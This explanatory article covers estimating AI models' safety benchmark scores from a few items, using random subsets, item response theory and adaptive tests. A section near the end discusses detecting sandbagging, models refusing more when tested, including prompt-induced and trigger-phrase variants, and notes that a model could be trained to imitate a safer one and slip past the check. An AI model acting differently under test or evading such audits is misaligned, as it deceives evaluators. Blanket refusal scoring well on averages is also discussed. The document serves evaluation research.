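# Estimating an AI model's overall risk score from a few test items or internal probes

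## What is being estimated, and why a few measurements can suffice

A safety benchmark is a set of test prompts, each with a rule for judging the answer. Developers and outside evaluators run these prompts on a language model to find out how often it behaves unsafely. Some prompts ask outright for help with a crime, while others try to argue the model out of a refusal or test its knowledge of dangerous biology. Evaluators then usually reduce thousands of answers to one number. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% rely mainly or entirely on the proportion of answers that pass or fail.

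Getting that number is slow. A full pass over modern benchmarks can take hundreds of thousands of responses, according to *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026), and developers repeat it for each version of a model they want to compare. Estimating the number from a small part of the test would save most of that work. Whether that is enough depends on what the evaluator wants to know and how much earlier models' results reveal about the new one.

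### The score and the table behind it

An item is one test prompt or task together with its scoring rule. For a benchmark of $N$ items, let $y_j$ be 1 if the model responds unsafely to item $j$ and 0 if it responds safely. The aggregate risk metric is a weighted average of these results over the fixed set of items,

$$R = \sum_{j=1}^{N} w_j\, y_j,$$

where the weights $w_j$ add up to 1. With equal weights, $R$ is simply the failure rate.

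Unequal weights can considerably change how much each category of harm adds to the overall risk score. Yu and colleagues propose multiplying the failure rate in each category by its share of real queries. In their example, Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, failed to refuse 2.2% of test requests about self-harm and 4.9% of those involving hate or toxicity. Such requests made up 0.05% and 0.14% of a public collection of real conversations, so the expected failures are about 1.1 and 6.9 per 100,000 queries. Weighting therefore widens the gap between the two categories from about twofold to about sixfold.

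The zeros and ones depend on earlier choices. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat an attack success rate (the share of attempts to elicit unsafe output that succeed) as an estimate of a quantity that evaluators have to define. They must decide what counts as success, which population of prompts they have in mind, and how to combine repeated attempts. The last choice alone can affect the result more than everything else. *Application*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, calculates that an attack that works 1% of the time on a single try will work at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time.

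The measured failure rate also depends on the judge, which is often another language model. Suppose the true failure rate is 10%, and the judge catches 90% of unsafe answers but also flags 5% of safe ones. The measured rate is then 0.9 × 10% + 0.05 × 90% = 13.5%. No choice of items can correct this error, and a subset that accurately estimates the full test's score will reproduce it.

Evaluators choose items using a table of results with one row per model and one column per item. The filled rows belong to calibration models, which evaluators have already run on the full test. The new model, called the target model, has a row that is still mostly empty. For the benchmark AIR-Bench 2024, Spagliardi and colleagues had 82 models and 5,694 items, or about 467,000 filled cells.

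### Four different targets

A shortened test can be used to estimate any of four quantities, and a method can estimate one well and another badly.

The most direct quantity to estimate is the full-benchmark score, the value of $R$ that the target model would get on all $N$ items. Researchers judge estimates of it by their root mean squared error (RMSE), the typical size of the gaps between estimated and true scores, or by their mean absolute error, the average size of those gaps.

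Ranking models correctly is a different problem from estimating their scores accurately. If a subset happens to be easier than the whole benchmark, every model's score on it rises by a similar amount. Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Almost Enough?*, call this the common shift. It makes all the scores wrong but doesn't change the ranking. Conversely, small errors in the scores can put closely matched models in the wrong order. Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, tested this on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of academic knowledge. With 10 items, no selection method could put two models 3.5 points apart in the right order at least 80% of the time. With 25 items, about half of the comparisons between 8-billion-parameter models were unreliable by that standard.

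Ability is the latent trait that a statistical model infers from the answers. On a safety benchmark, it represents the tendency to give the response that the benchmark rewards. Ability often tracks the benchmark score closely. *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-Based Evaluation* found a correlation of 0.99 between the two on Civil Comments, a dataset in Stanford's HELM evaluation suite. But the scales differ, and models with similar scores near the top can have very different estimated abilities. On the Anthropic Red Team benchmark, 67 of the 77 models that Spagliardi and colleagues examined scored above 0.95 for safety, while their estimated abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Some of that spread arises because the ability scale stretches differences near 100%. On 1,000 items, a score of 0.957 means 43 failures and a score of 0.999 means one, and a single failure gives little evidence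 of a model's exact ability.

The fourth quantity, the rate of harm in deployment, is presumably the one the public cares about, and a benchmark score may predict it poorly. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI had a new model write the next reply in past ChatGPT conversations and counted misbehaviour in the replies. They compared this simulation with the company's usual tests on deliberately difficult prompts. Among types of misbehaviour whose real frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after release, and in cases that both methods covered, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly 92% of the time. The difficult prompts did so 54% of the time, barely better than chance. The simulation's estimates of frequency were sometimes far off; for one behaviour, it predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000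 replies, and the real figure was 35.2.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) lists three requirements for drawing a claim about deployment from a test result: enough items, test prompts that resemble real use, and reason to think that success on these prompts reflects a general property of the model. Choosing items well helps only with the first. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) gives the same warning about its own short tests, which reproduce the full benchmark and therefore share any flaws it has.

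### The baseline: a random subset

The simplest way to shorten a test is to draw $k$ items at random, all equally likely, and take the failure rate among them. This doesn't require results from earlier models. The average result over all possible draws equals the full score, so the method is unbiased.

How far a single draw strays depends on the variance of the results, the average squared distance from their mean. For yes-or-no results with failure rate $p$ the variance is $p(1-p)$, which is largest when half the items fail and zero when all results are the same. The standard error, the typical gap between the subset's failure rate and the full one, is

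$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{p(1-p)} \times \sqrt{\frac{N-k}{k(N-1)}}.$$

The second factor, which Ling and colleagues use, corrects for the benchmark's finite size. It falls to zero when $k = N$ because no untested items remain.

If a model fails 10% of a 1,000-item benchmark and an evaluator draws 50 items, the first factor is $\sqrt{0.09} = 0.3$ and the second is $\sqrt{950/(50 \times 999)} \approx 0.138$. Their product is a standard error of about 4.1 percentage points. Leaving out the correction for the finite benchmark gives 4.2, so the size of the full test barely matters here. The evaluator expects 5 failures but will often see anything from 3 to 7, giving estimates from 6% to 14%. With 100 items the standard error drops to 2.8 points, and with 250 to 1.6.

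Any cleverer method has to beat random sampling, and the evidence on how easily it can do so is mixed. *tinyBenchmarks* (2024), an early and influential paper, reported that random sampling on the knowledge test MMLU needed more than 400 items to match its own method at 100. Later comparisons have been more favorable to random sampling. Yauney and colleagues found it competitive once the subset reached about 250 items. Across 44 text benchmarks and six subset sizes, Ling and colleagues measured an average error of 3.47 points for random subsets, 3.65 for tinyBenchmarks and 6.52 for Anchor Points, another well-known selection method. The tinyBenchmarks paper had split models into old and new at random, so the new ones resembled those its method had learned from. This probably made the method look better, though it may not explain the whole difference. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data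 Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) tested 11 methods on 19 benchmarks and found that a random sample plus a regression, fitted to past results to predict the missing answers, outperformed most of them.

Evaluators commonly draw one random subset and reuse it for every model, so an unlucky draw misleads them about all the models at once, a weakness that the average error does not show. Language models tend to fail the same items, so their results correlate. Correlation measures how far two quantities rise and fall together, from −1 through 0 (no linear relation) to 1. Ling and colleagues show that the shared part of the error does not average away as more models join the comparison. In the example above, if every model has the same variance and any two models' results correlate at 0.25, the shared error is $0.041 \times \sqrt{0.25}$, about 2.1 points, however many models the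 evaluators test. To reduce the error, Ling and colleagues draw many random subsets and keep the one on which a few inexpensive models score closest to their averages on a larger pool. This lowered the average error on the text benchmarks from 3.47 to 2.92 points.

### Why a selection can beat its size

The standard error above does not take into account earlier models' results on the same items. Suppose the 1,000 items fall into 20 groups of 50, and every earlier model has either passed all the items in a group or failed them all. The benchmark then contains only 20 separate pieces of information, and one item from each group gives the exact score of any new model that follows the pattern. Twenty items chosen at random would leave a standard error of 6.6 points at a 10% failure rate, because they would miss some groups and sample others more than once.

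Real items and benchmarks overlap only partly. When two measurements have correlation $r$ across models, the best straight-line prediction of one from the other explains a fraction $r^2$ of its variance. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, two tests of whether models refuse harmful requests, and found a correlation of 0.89. Ability on one therefore explains 79% of the variance in the other, which cuts the typical prediction error by a little more than half. An equally strong negative correlation would work just as well.

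Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected public scores for 84 models on 133 capability benchmarks and found that two numbers per model accounted for over 90% of the variation on the benchmarks that models had in common. Five benchmarks were enough to recover a model's other known scores with a median error of 3.93 points. However, only 23% of the possible model-benchmark pairs had scores, and those scores came from different sources. Safety results also may not be as repetitive as capability results.

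Statisticians describe the use of such past evidence with a prior and a posterior. The prior is what the evaluator believes about the target model's score before testing it, and how uncertain that belief is. The posterior is the updated belief after testing. Suppose that comparable models had failure rates averaging 10%, with a typical spread of 3 points, and that the target model fails 8 of 50 random items, or 16%. If both uncertainties follow a normal distribution, the evaluator weights the 10% and the 16% by the inverse of their variances. The sample, with its standard error of 4.1 points, gets about a third of the weight, and the posterior centres on 12.1% with an uncertainty of 2.4 points. Without the prior, the evaluator would need well over a hundred random items to be this precise.

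That gain depends on the prior being accurate. If the new model had failed 13 of the 50 items (26%), the same weights would give an estimate of 15.5%, which is far too low if the model really is much worse than its predecessors. The posterior uncertainty would still be only 2.4 points.

Kaur applies the same rule to a choice between two hypotheses, multiplying the prior odds by the ratio of the result's probabilities under each. If the hypotheses are harm rates of 1% and 0.5%, with even prior odds, a run of 520 prompts without a harmful answer lowers the probability of the higher rate from 50% to about 7%. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same run lowers it only to about 44%.

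### A model of single answers

To pick individual items, evaluators need some account of how each answer depends on the model and on the item. Item response theory (IRT) is the usual choice, most often in the form of the two-parameter logistic model:

$$P(\text{pass}) = \sigma\big(a(\theta - b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

Here $\theta$ is the ability of the model under test, and passing means giving the response that the benchmark rewards, such as refusing a harmful request. The difficulty $b$ is the ability at which a model passes the item half the time. The discrimination $a$ sets how sharply the chance of passing rises around that point. The formula also makes the strong assumption that a model's answers are independent of one another once $\theta$ is known, so a single number per model has to account for all the correlation between items.

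Fisher information states how much one answer should narrow the estimate of ability:

$$I(\theta) = a^2\, P(1-P).$$

Consider a model with ability 1 and three items. The first has $a = 2$ and $b = 1$, so the model passes it half the time and the information is 4 × 0.25 = 1. The second is equally discriminating but much easier ($b = -2$). The model passes it 99.8% of the time and the information is about 0.01, so it would take a hundred such items to equal the first. The third has the right difficulty but a discrimination of only 0.5, so its information is 0.06. Information adds up across items, and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly one over the square root of the total, so ten items like the first bring it to about 0.32. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that discrimination varied roughly tenfold within each of the eight safety benchmarks they studied. Because the formula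 squares $a$, items of equally suitable difficulty can then differ roughly a hundredfold in information.

The two-parameter model and the practice of choosing questions by how much information they provide both come from educational testing. Lord's 1980 textbook set out the theory for practical exams, and in 1984 Weiss and Kingsbury applied it to computerised tests that adapt to each student. Methods that choose each item based on the answers so far developed from these tests.

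An evaluator who wants the risk score must convert the estimated ability into a score. The direct way is to calculate the chance of failure, $1 - P$, for every item at the estimated $\theta$ and average over the benchmark. Many items in that average, such as weak attacks that nearly every model resists, give almost no information about ability, but each counts in full towards the risk score if the target model fails it.

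### Three routes to an estimate

One route is to predict the missing results from past models. IRT predicts individual answers, while a Gaussian model can predict scores on whole benchmarks. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) treats estimating a score from a few new queries as the same problem as filling in scores for pairs of models and tasks that nobody has run. Prediction could save the most measurements, but it also depends most heavily on the target model resembling the calibration models. Items that every calibration model passed seem useless for prediction, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, like most users of IRT, dropped them before fitting. If a new model failed those items, the estimate would miss it.

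Evaluators can avoid that dependence by drawing items at random with known probabilities and reweighting the results accordingly. The estimate is then right on average for any target model, including one unlike any earlier model, and past results are used only to reduce the scatter. Zhang and colleagues built an estimator of this kind that consistently beat the plain average of a random sample, even for models stronger than those in the calibration set, but the gains were generally modest.

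Evaluators can also use an internal probe, a small classifier or projection that takes the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing a prompt) and returns a value meant to indicate a behaviour. Getting this value can take much less work than generating and judging a full answer. Evaluators first have to establish how the value relates to unsafe answers, using items for which they have both the value and a judged answer, and the relation may not hold for the next model.

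## Short tests for eight safety benchmarks

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, two of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests advanced AI systems), ran what they describe as the largest study so far to apply IRT to safety benchmarks. They sent 5,255 items from eight benchmarks to 192 chat models, ranging from open models with a billion parameters to commercial ones such as GPT, Claude and Gemini. They collected one answer per item from each model at temperature zero, which makes a model pick its most probable next word each time. They then dropped items that had no valid score or on which all the models agreed, leaving 5,067.

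| Benchmark | What it tests | How answers are scored | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | refusing harmful requests | search for set phrases | 520 |
| HarmBench | refusing harmful requests | language model as judge | 296 |
| SORRY-Bench | refusing harmful requests | language model trained to judge | 438 |
| Do-Not-Answer | refusing harmful requests | classifier | 802 |
| Adversarial Humanities Benchmark (AHB) | refusing harmful requests | language model as judge | 676 |
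| OR-Bench-Hard | answering harmless requests that look harmful | language model as judge | 1,318 |
| Health-ORSC | handling health requests that are harmful in context | search for set phrases | 200 |
| TruthfulQA | answering truthfully | similarity to reference answers | 817 |

Scoring only one answer per item leaves noise in the results. When the researchers sent the same items to the same hosted models again, a median of 2.8% of scores changed on Do-Not-Answer and 25% on TruthfulQA, where a small change in wording can push an answer across the judge's threshold. If scores are equally likely to change in either direction, the full TruthfulQA score moves by less than 2 points. The noise affects a short test more because each item carries more weight.

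### Fitting thousands of items with fewer than 200 models

The two-parameter model has a difficulty and a discrimination parameter for every item, so the researchers had to estimate 2,636 parameters for OR-Bench-Hard from fewer than 200 models. Educational testing usually has far more test-takers than questions. In *The stability of IRT parameters under several test equating conditions*, Weber, Becker and colleagues (2026) cite a common recommendation of 500 test-takers for a stable two-parameter fit. In their own simulations, samples below 100 were too small to recover the parameters adequately.

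With few models, an item can easily split them perfectly by luck, so that every model with an ability above the item's difficulty passes and every model below it fails. Maximum likelihood, the standard fitting method, selects the parameters that make the observed answers most probable. For such an item, a higher discrimination always makes them more probable, so there is no best value. If the nearest models are 0.5 away on either side, the formula gives each of their results a probability of 0.73 with a discrimination of 2, and 0.993 with a discrimination of 10.

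Choosing items by their discrimination then makes the problem worse, because the highest estimates tend to have the largest upward errors. In *Estimability before accuracy* (2026), Özdemir simulated classroom tests with 20 questions whose true discriminations all lay between 1 and 2. With 40 students and no missing answers, the largest fitted discrimination averaged 5.77, and with 200 students it still averaged 2.64. Since Fisher information depends on the square of the discrimination, an item with a true discrimination of 2 and a fitted one of 5.77 looks more than eight times as informative as it is. The danger also grows when a smaller share of the items is chosen, according to *Item usage in a multidimensional computerized adaptive test (MCAT)*, a study of a quality-of-life questionnaire. A 25-item test drawn from thousands of items is therefore especially risky.

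Fonseca Rivera and colleagues dealt with this by adding priors to the fit. They put a log-normal prior on discrimination, which makes very high values improbable unless the data strongly support them, and a normal prior on the term that sets an item's difficulty. To test this, they randomly split the models in half and fitted each half separately. They then took the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half and measured how much of that discrimination remained in the other. Averaged over ten splits, the items kept only 28% of their discrimination on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench without priors, compared with 68% and 76% with priors.

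That is a large improvement, but a third of the apparent discrimination on AdvBench still came from chance. An item that retains 68% of its discrimination retains only 46% of its peak information. The final fits used all the models, so they should be more stable than these fits to half of them, but the study has no second cohort of that size to confirm this.

It is not clear that the data can support a separate discrimination for each item, as the short tests assume. Equal discriminations did better on seven of the eight benchmarks under one standard criterion for comparing models, which penalises extra parameters heavily. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues set this criterion aside because likelihood-ratio tests rejected equal discriminations on all eight. Evidence from held-out answers is harder for them to dismiss. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*,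 fitted IRT models to results for 81 language models on HarmBench and measured how well each fit predicted answers they had held back. Log-loss, which is lower when the fit gives higher probabilities to the actual answers, was 0.330 with equal discriminations and 0.470 with separate ones. However, a version with yet another parameter per item did slightly better than either, so having too many parameters cannot be the whole explanation.

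The choice of software can also affect the estimates. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, compared four estimation tools in 18,000 simulated conditions based on real benchmarks. The classical tools could become too slow on large benchmarks, while the scalable ones could give unreliable rankings and item estimates when there were few models or their abilities did not follow a normal distribution. We should expect abilities to cluster because language models come in families. For example, 36 of the 192 models in the safety study belong to Alibaba's Qwen family.

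### Is there one safety score to estimate?

A short test can accurately measure only what its items have in common. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues examined what the eight benchmarks share by estimating a separate ability on each benchmark for the 134 models with complete results. They then applied factor analysis, which looks for a small number of hidden quantities, or factors, that would reproduce the correlations between the eight abilities. If a single safety trait explained the correlations, one factor would be enough.

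One factor explained 47% of the variance between models, two explained 69% and three 77%. The researchers named the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB are at the opposite end of refusal strictness from OR-Bench-Hard. Models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones, so ability on OR-Bench-Hard correlates negatively with ability on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench (−0.67 to −0.77). Refusal strictness is correlated with contextual harm (0.65) but almost unrelated to truthfulness (0.01).

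There is strong evidence for more than one factor, but weaker evidence that there are exactly three. One test for the number of factors indicated three, and a variant of it indicated two. The researchers also fitted models with one to four abilities directly to the individual answers. Adding a second ability improved predictions of held-out models' answers by far the most, adding a third improved them about half as much, and adding a fourth helped little. The researchers conclude that there are at least two abilities, but that they cannot tell from their data whether there are two or three.

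The groupings are also a little strange. AdvBench consists of plainly harmful requests, yet it groups with Health-ORSC, a health benchmark, and not with HarmBench. Do-Not-Answer, another test of refusal, groups with TruthfulQA. The scoring methods may explain some of this. AdvBench and Health-ORSC are both scored by searching for set phrases, while the four benchmarks that load on refusal strictness all use a language model as the judge. The remaining two use a classifier and a similarity score. Models that phrase their refusals unusually could do badly on both phrase-matched tests for reasons unrelated to harm. Scoring all the answers with one judge would show how much the factors depend on the scoring method rather than the models.

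The factors that a factor analysis can find also depend on which benchmarks it includes. *BenchMIRT* (2026), from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), analysed 100 models on ten safety benchmarks and six reasoning benchmarks, and found two main dimensions, safety and general reasoning. BBQ, a test of social bias that researchers usually count as a safety benchmark, had a correlation of 0.85 with reasoning and −0.06 with safety. The eight benchmarks of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues include no reasoning tests, so their truthfulness factor could partly reflect how capable a model is.

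Even a single benchmark may measure more than one trait. Stewart and colleagues divided HarmBench into direct requests, requests set in a longer context, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. Giving each group its own ability lowered the log-loss from 0.322, the best result with a single ability, to 0.258. Much of this improvement came from the copyright items, perhaps because reproducing a text depends on whether the model memorised it. Without them, separating direct from contextual requests lowered the log-loss only from 0.293 to 0.278. This smaller improvement appeared in all five random divisions of the data, but it raised the typical probability given to the actual result only from about 74.6% to 75.7%. One ability may therefore be a workable approximation for a short test of ordinary harmful requests, but it is a poor one for all eight benchmarks together.

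### Why an average can reward refusing everything

Five of the eight benchmarks reward refusing harmful requests, and only OR-Bench-Hard purely tests answering harmless ones. A plain average of these six scores can rank a model that refuses every request above a more useful one. The model that refuses everything scores 100% on five benchmarks and 0% on the sixth, for an average of 83%. A model that refuses 80% of the harmful requests and answers 80% of the harmless ones averages 80%.

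Mixing benchmarks that pull in opposite directions also makes the average harder to estimate. If three benchmark results have the same spread and their average correlation is $\bar r$, the variance of their mean is proportional to

$$\frac{1 + 2\bar r}{3}.$$

For HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, $\bar r$ is −0.18. Reversing OR-Bench-Hard, so that refusing scores well there too, makes both negative correlations positive and raises $\bar r$ to 0.78. The formula then gives 0.85 instead of 0.21, so the models' averages spread twice as widely and errors of the same size cause fewer ranking mistakes. With 25 adaptively chosen items, the correlation between the estimated and true rankings rose from 0.79 to 0.96.

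Fonseca Rivera and colleagues saw the same effect for the average of all eight benchmarks. With 25 random items, reversing OR-Bench-Hard raised the correlation from 0.65 to 0.82. None of their methods for selecting items improved on random selection by that much.

But the reversed average measures how strict a model is, which isn't the same as how safe it is. In the example with six benchmarks, the model that refuses everything would score 100%, and the useful model would drop to 70%. Reversing the benchmark makes the average easier to predict but less useful for deciding which model to release. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues recommend reporting abilities separately and justifying the weights in any combined score. An evaluator who wants a balance between refusing and answering can estimate each with its own short test, then combine the results.

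### How much the selected items gained

To test their selections, the researchers randomly split the models 20 times, using three quarters for calibration and holding out one quarter. They used only the calibration models to fit the two-parameter model and choose the items. They then fitted a regression to the same calibration models to predict the full score from the short-test result and the estimated ability.

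For comparison, they drew 100 random item sets of the same size, took the same number from each benchmark, and used the same regression procedure. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt found that this baseline is hard to beat. Both methods use the regression, so any difference between them comes from the choice of items.

The researchers built one fixed test of 25 items for each of the three abilities. In the table, the RMSE is on a scale from 0 to 1, so an RMSE of 0.047 means 4.7 percentage points. The rank correlation is 1 when the short test puts the models in exactly the right order.

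| Ability | RMSE, selected items | RMSE, random items | Rank correlation, selected | Rank correlation, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | 0.047 | 0.062 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Truthfulness | 0.041 | 0.048 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Contextual harm | 0.065 | 0.067 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

Compared with random items, selected items cut the error by 24% for refusal strictness and 15% for truthfulness, but by only 3% for contextual harm. Ranking improved most clearly for truthfulness, but that gain depended on giving truthfulness its own test. When the researchers spread the same number of items across all eight benchmarks, the rank correlation for TruthfulQA fell from 0.73 to 0.60.

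Together the three tests contain 75 items, less than 2% of the suite. Calibrating them took about a million answers (192 × 5,255). The tests save about 5,180 answers for each new model, so an organisation that ran the whole calibration itself would need to test about 195 more models, or versions of models, to save as many answers as the calibration used. The researchers have released their results, so anyone willing to rely on the same models and judges can skip the calibration.

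They also tried adaptive tests, which choose each item based on the model's previous answers. With about ten items, these tests estimated the full scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard with 18–34% less error than ten random items, and ranked the models with correlations of 0.92 to 0.94. At 25 items, the advantage shrank to 4–21%. By 50 items, random subsets estimated the score as well as or better than adaptive selection on five of the eight benchmarks.

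This is probably because the two methods make different kinds of error. Going from 10 random items to 50 cuts the standard error of their average by a factor of at least 2.2, and by more on a small benchmark such as Health-ORSC, where 50 items are a quarter of the whole. An adaptive test uses its most informative items early, so later ones add less. It also predicts the unused items from a single ability. If some of those items depend on something else, more questions about that ability will not remove the error.

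On the average of all eight benchmarks with OR-Bench-Hard reversed, adaptive selection stayed more accurate than a random subset up to a larger number of items. At 25 items its error was 22% lower than that of a random subset, which needed about 55 items to do as well. Beyond 100 items the two were practically equal. The fixed test was better than random between 10 and 50 items and worse after that. Selecting items is worthwhile for an evaluator who can run only ten or twenty per model. At a hundred items, a random subset is about as accurate and doesn't require estimating thousands of item parameters.

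As in the tinyBenchmarks paper, the random splits probably favour selection somewhat, because versions of the same model can land on opposite sides of a split. The cohort includes both GPT-4o mini and a dated release of it, for example. In a blog post about the study, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues write that future models will need their own calibration, and they do not claim that their items will stay informative.

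### Detecting models that behave differently under test

A short test is of little use if the model behaves more safely during the test than it does otherwise. Sandbagging usually means that a model deliberately hides its capabilities, but here it means that the model deliberately refuses more than it normally would. Researchers can look for this with IRT because it gives a probability for the whole pattern of answers, not only for the total.

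Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used a person-fit statistic that comes from educational testing, where strange patterns can point to cheating or careless answers. Let $P_j$ be the probability that a model with the estimated ability passes item $j$, and let $x_j$ be 1 if it passed and 0 if it failed. The log-probability of the pattern is

$$\ell = \sum_j \big[x_j \ln P_j + (1-x_j)\ln(1-P_j)\big],$$

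and the statistic compares it with what is normal at that ability:

$$l_z = \frac{\ell - \text{mean}(\ell)}{\text{standard deviation}(\ell)}.$$

Suppose a model's chances of passing four items are 95%, 80%, 20% and 5%. If it passes the two easy items and fails the two hard ones, $l_z$ is 0.7, which is unremarkable. If it fails the easy items and passes the hard ones, its score is still two out of four, but $l_z$ is −6.5.

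To create sandbagging models, the researchers used a system prompt (a standing instruction that the model reads before the user's request) to tell each model that it was being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. They worded this as a plain instruction, a persona or an incentive. In some runs the instruction applied to every item, in others only to the type of harm the model was worst at refusing, and in others only to requests containing a trigger phrase. They ran these models on 196 direct requests from HarmBench and flagged any run whose $l_z$ was −0.87 or lower, a threshold that also flags 10% of ordinary models.

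The $l_z$ statistic flagged 90% of the runs in which the model was cautious about one type of harm, and 97% of those with a trigger phrase. These models refused some difficult requests while complying with easier ones, a pattern that $l_z$ detects. It flagged only 35% of the runs in which the model was cautious about everything, because such a model looks like an ordinary one with higher ability. Of these runs, it flagged 7 of the 10 that used the incentive wording but only 4 of the 21 that used the other two wordings.

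These percentages come from only 10 or 11 runs for each combination of wording and scope. If the true detection rate were 70%, all ten of ten runs would still succeed about 3% of the time. If 5 of 100 models were selectively sandbagging and the test caught 90% of them, it would flag four or five of those and nine or ten of the other 95, so about two thirds of the flags would be false alarms.

Comparing a model's ability with an earlier estimate catches many of the runs that the person-fit statistic misses. The researchers estimated ability again from a 40-item test and flagged a model if the estimate had changed by more than the smallest amount such a test can reliably detect. General caution raised the estimate by a median of 1.69, enough to lift the chance of passing an item with a discrimination of 1 from 50% to 84%. The comparison caught 84% of the general-caution runs, including every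 plain and persona run that the person-fit statistic had missed. Selective caution changed the estimate by only 0.24 to 0.35, so the comparison adds less there. Together, the two checks detected 94% to 97% of the runs, whichever requests the caution applied to. Their combined false-alarm rate is at least the 10% of the person-fit check alone, and probably higher.

The comparison needs an earlier estimate from when the model was behaving normally. No such estimate exists for a model that has been cautious in every evaluation since its release. The cause of a large shift is also unclear, because a real improvement in the model's refusals will produce the same rise in ability.

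An evaluator who has also kept a model's earlier answers can use them to detect changes that don't affect its ability. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected answers to 500 items again from 16 hosted models and matched them to the original records, correctly identifying 13 of 14 distinct models. Something had changed in one model hosted under the same name, because its answers differed from those of two months earlier on 33.6% of TruthfulQA items, compared with the 2% expected from repeated runs.

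Each of these checks requires more than a ten-item adaptive test. The person-fit results above used 196 items, and a repeat with 100 items and the plain wording gave similar rates, but the study reports no results for shorter tests. The formula suggests that a very short adaptive test would do badly. Adaptive tests favour items that the model has about an even chance of passing, and when $P_j$ is 0.5, a pass and a failure are equally probable, so neither is surprising. An auditor also needs some items that are clearly easy or clearly hard for the model, which an efficient test leaves out.

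The study induced sandbagging only by prompting, and the researchers do not claim that their methods would catch a model trained to escape detection. With the published item parameters, a developer could in principle train a model to imitate a safer one by refusing requests up to a chosen difficulty and complying with the rest. Its $l_z$ would then look normal, and only a record of its earlier behaviour could reveal the imitation.

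## Choosing each item from the answers so far

A fixed short test gives every model the same items, including some that are far too easy or too hard for that model. An adaptive test chooses the items while the model is answering. The evaluator starts from a first guess at the model's ability, usually the middle of the scale, and then repeats four steps:

1. Calculate the Fisher information of every unused item at the current estimate.
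2. Give the model the item with the most information.
3. Judge the answer as a pass or a failure.
4. Estimate the ability again from all the answers so far.

The loop ends after a set number of items or when the estimate is precise enough. The difficulties and discriminations come from the calibration models and stay fixed throughout.

### One round by hand

Suppose the prior for the model's ability is a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1) and there are only three items. The items compare as follows at ability 0.

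| Item | Discrimination $a$ | Difficulty $b$ | Chance of passing | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 0.12 | 0.42 |
| C | 0.8 | −1 | 0.69 | 0.14 |

The evaluator chooses item B, even though the model will probably fail it. Item A's result is harder to predict, but item B's discrimination is twice as high, and the formula squares discrimination.

The new estimate is the ability at which the posterior is highest. Setting the slope of the log-posterior to zero gives

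$$\hat\theta = \sum_j a_j\big(x_j - P_j(\hat\theta)\big),$$

where $x_j$ is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and the sum covers the items answered so far. After a pass on item B the condition is $\hat\theta = 2(1 - P)$, which holds at exactly 1.0, where $P$ is 0.5. After a failure it is $\hat\theta = -2P$, which holds at about −0.17.

A pass moves the estimate nearly six times as far as a failure. A model of ability 0 fails this item 88% of the time, so a failure is roughly what the evaluator expected. The estimate has to rise a long way to make a pass plausible. A pass also reduces the standard error more, from 1 to 0.71. A failure reduces it only to 0.87, because the new estimate of −0.17 is still far below the item's difficulty.

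The evaluator calculates the score by averaging the observed result with the predicted chances of passing the other two items. The score is (1 + 0.73 + 0.83) / 3, or 85%, after a pass and (0 + 0.46 + 0.66) / 3, or 37%, after a failure. The raw pass rate on the items given would be 100% or 0%. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) points out that this raw rate may not resemble the benchmark score even on a long adaptive test, because the rule picks informative items rather than representative ones. For example, a very safe model will mostly be given the attacks most likely to work on it.

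### Results on six safety benchmarks

Spagliardi and colleagues tried this loop on six safety benchmarks with between 29 and 82 models each. They held out ten models at a time, fit the two-parameter model to the rest, and averaged the results over 70 to 100 random splits. They measured success by the rank correlation between the ten models' estimated abilities and their scores on the full benchmark. The table shows the shortest adaptive test that reached a correlation of 0.90, along with the correlations for other selections of the same length. The random column gives the better result from ranking models by pass rate or by estimated ability.

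| Benchmark | Models | All items | Items given | Adaptive | Fixed, marginal information | Fixed, total information | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 82 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 77 | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| HarmBench | 77 | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 77 | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
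| WMDP (biology) | 29 | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| SafetyBench | 29 | 11,435 | over 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.97 |

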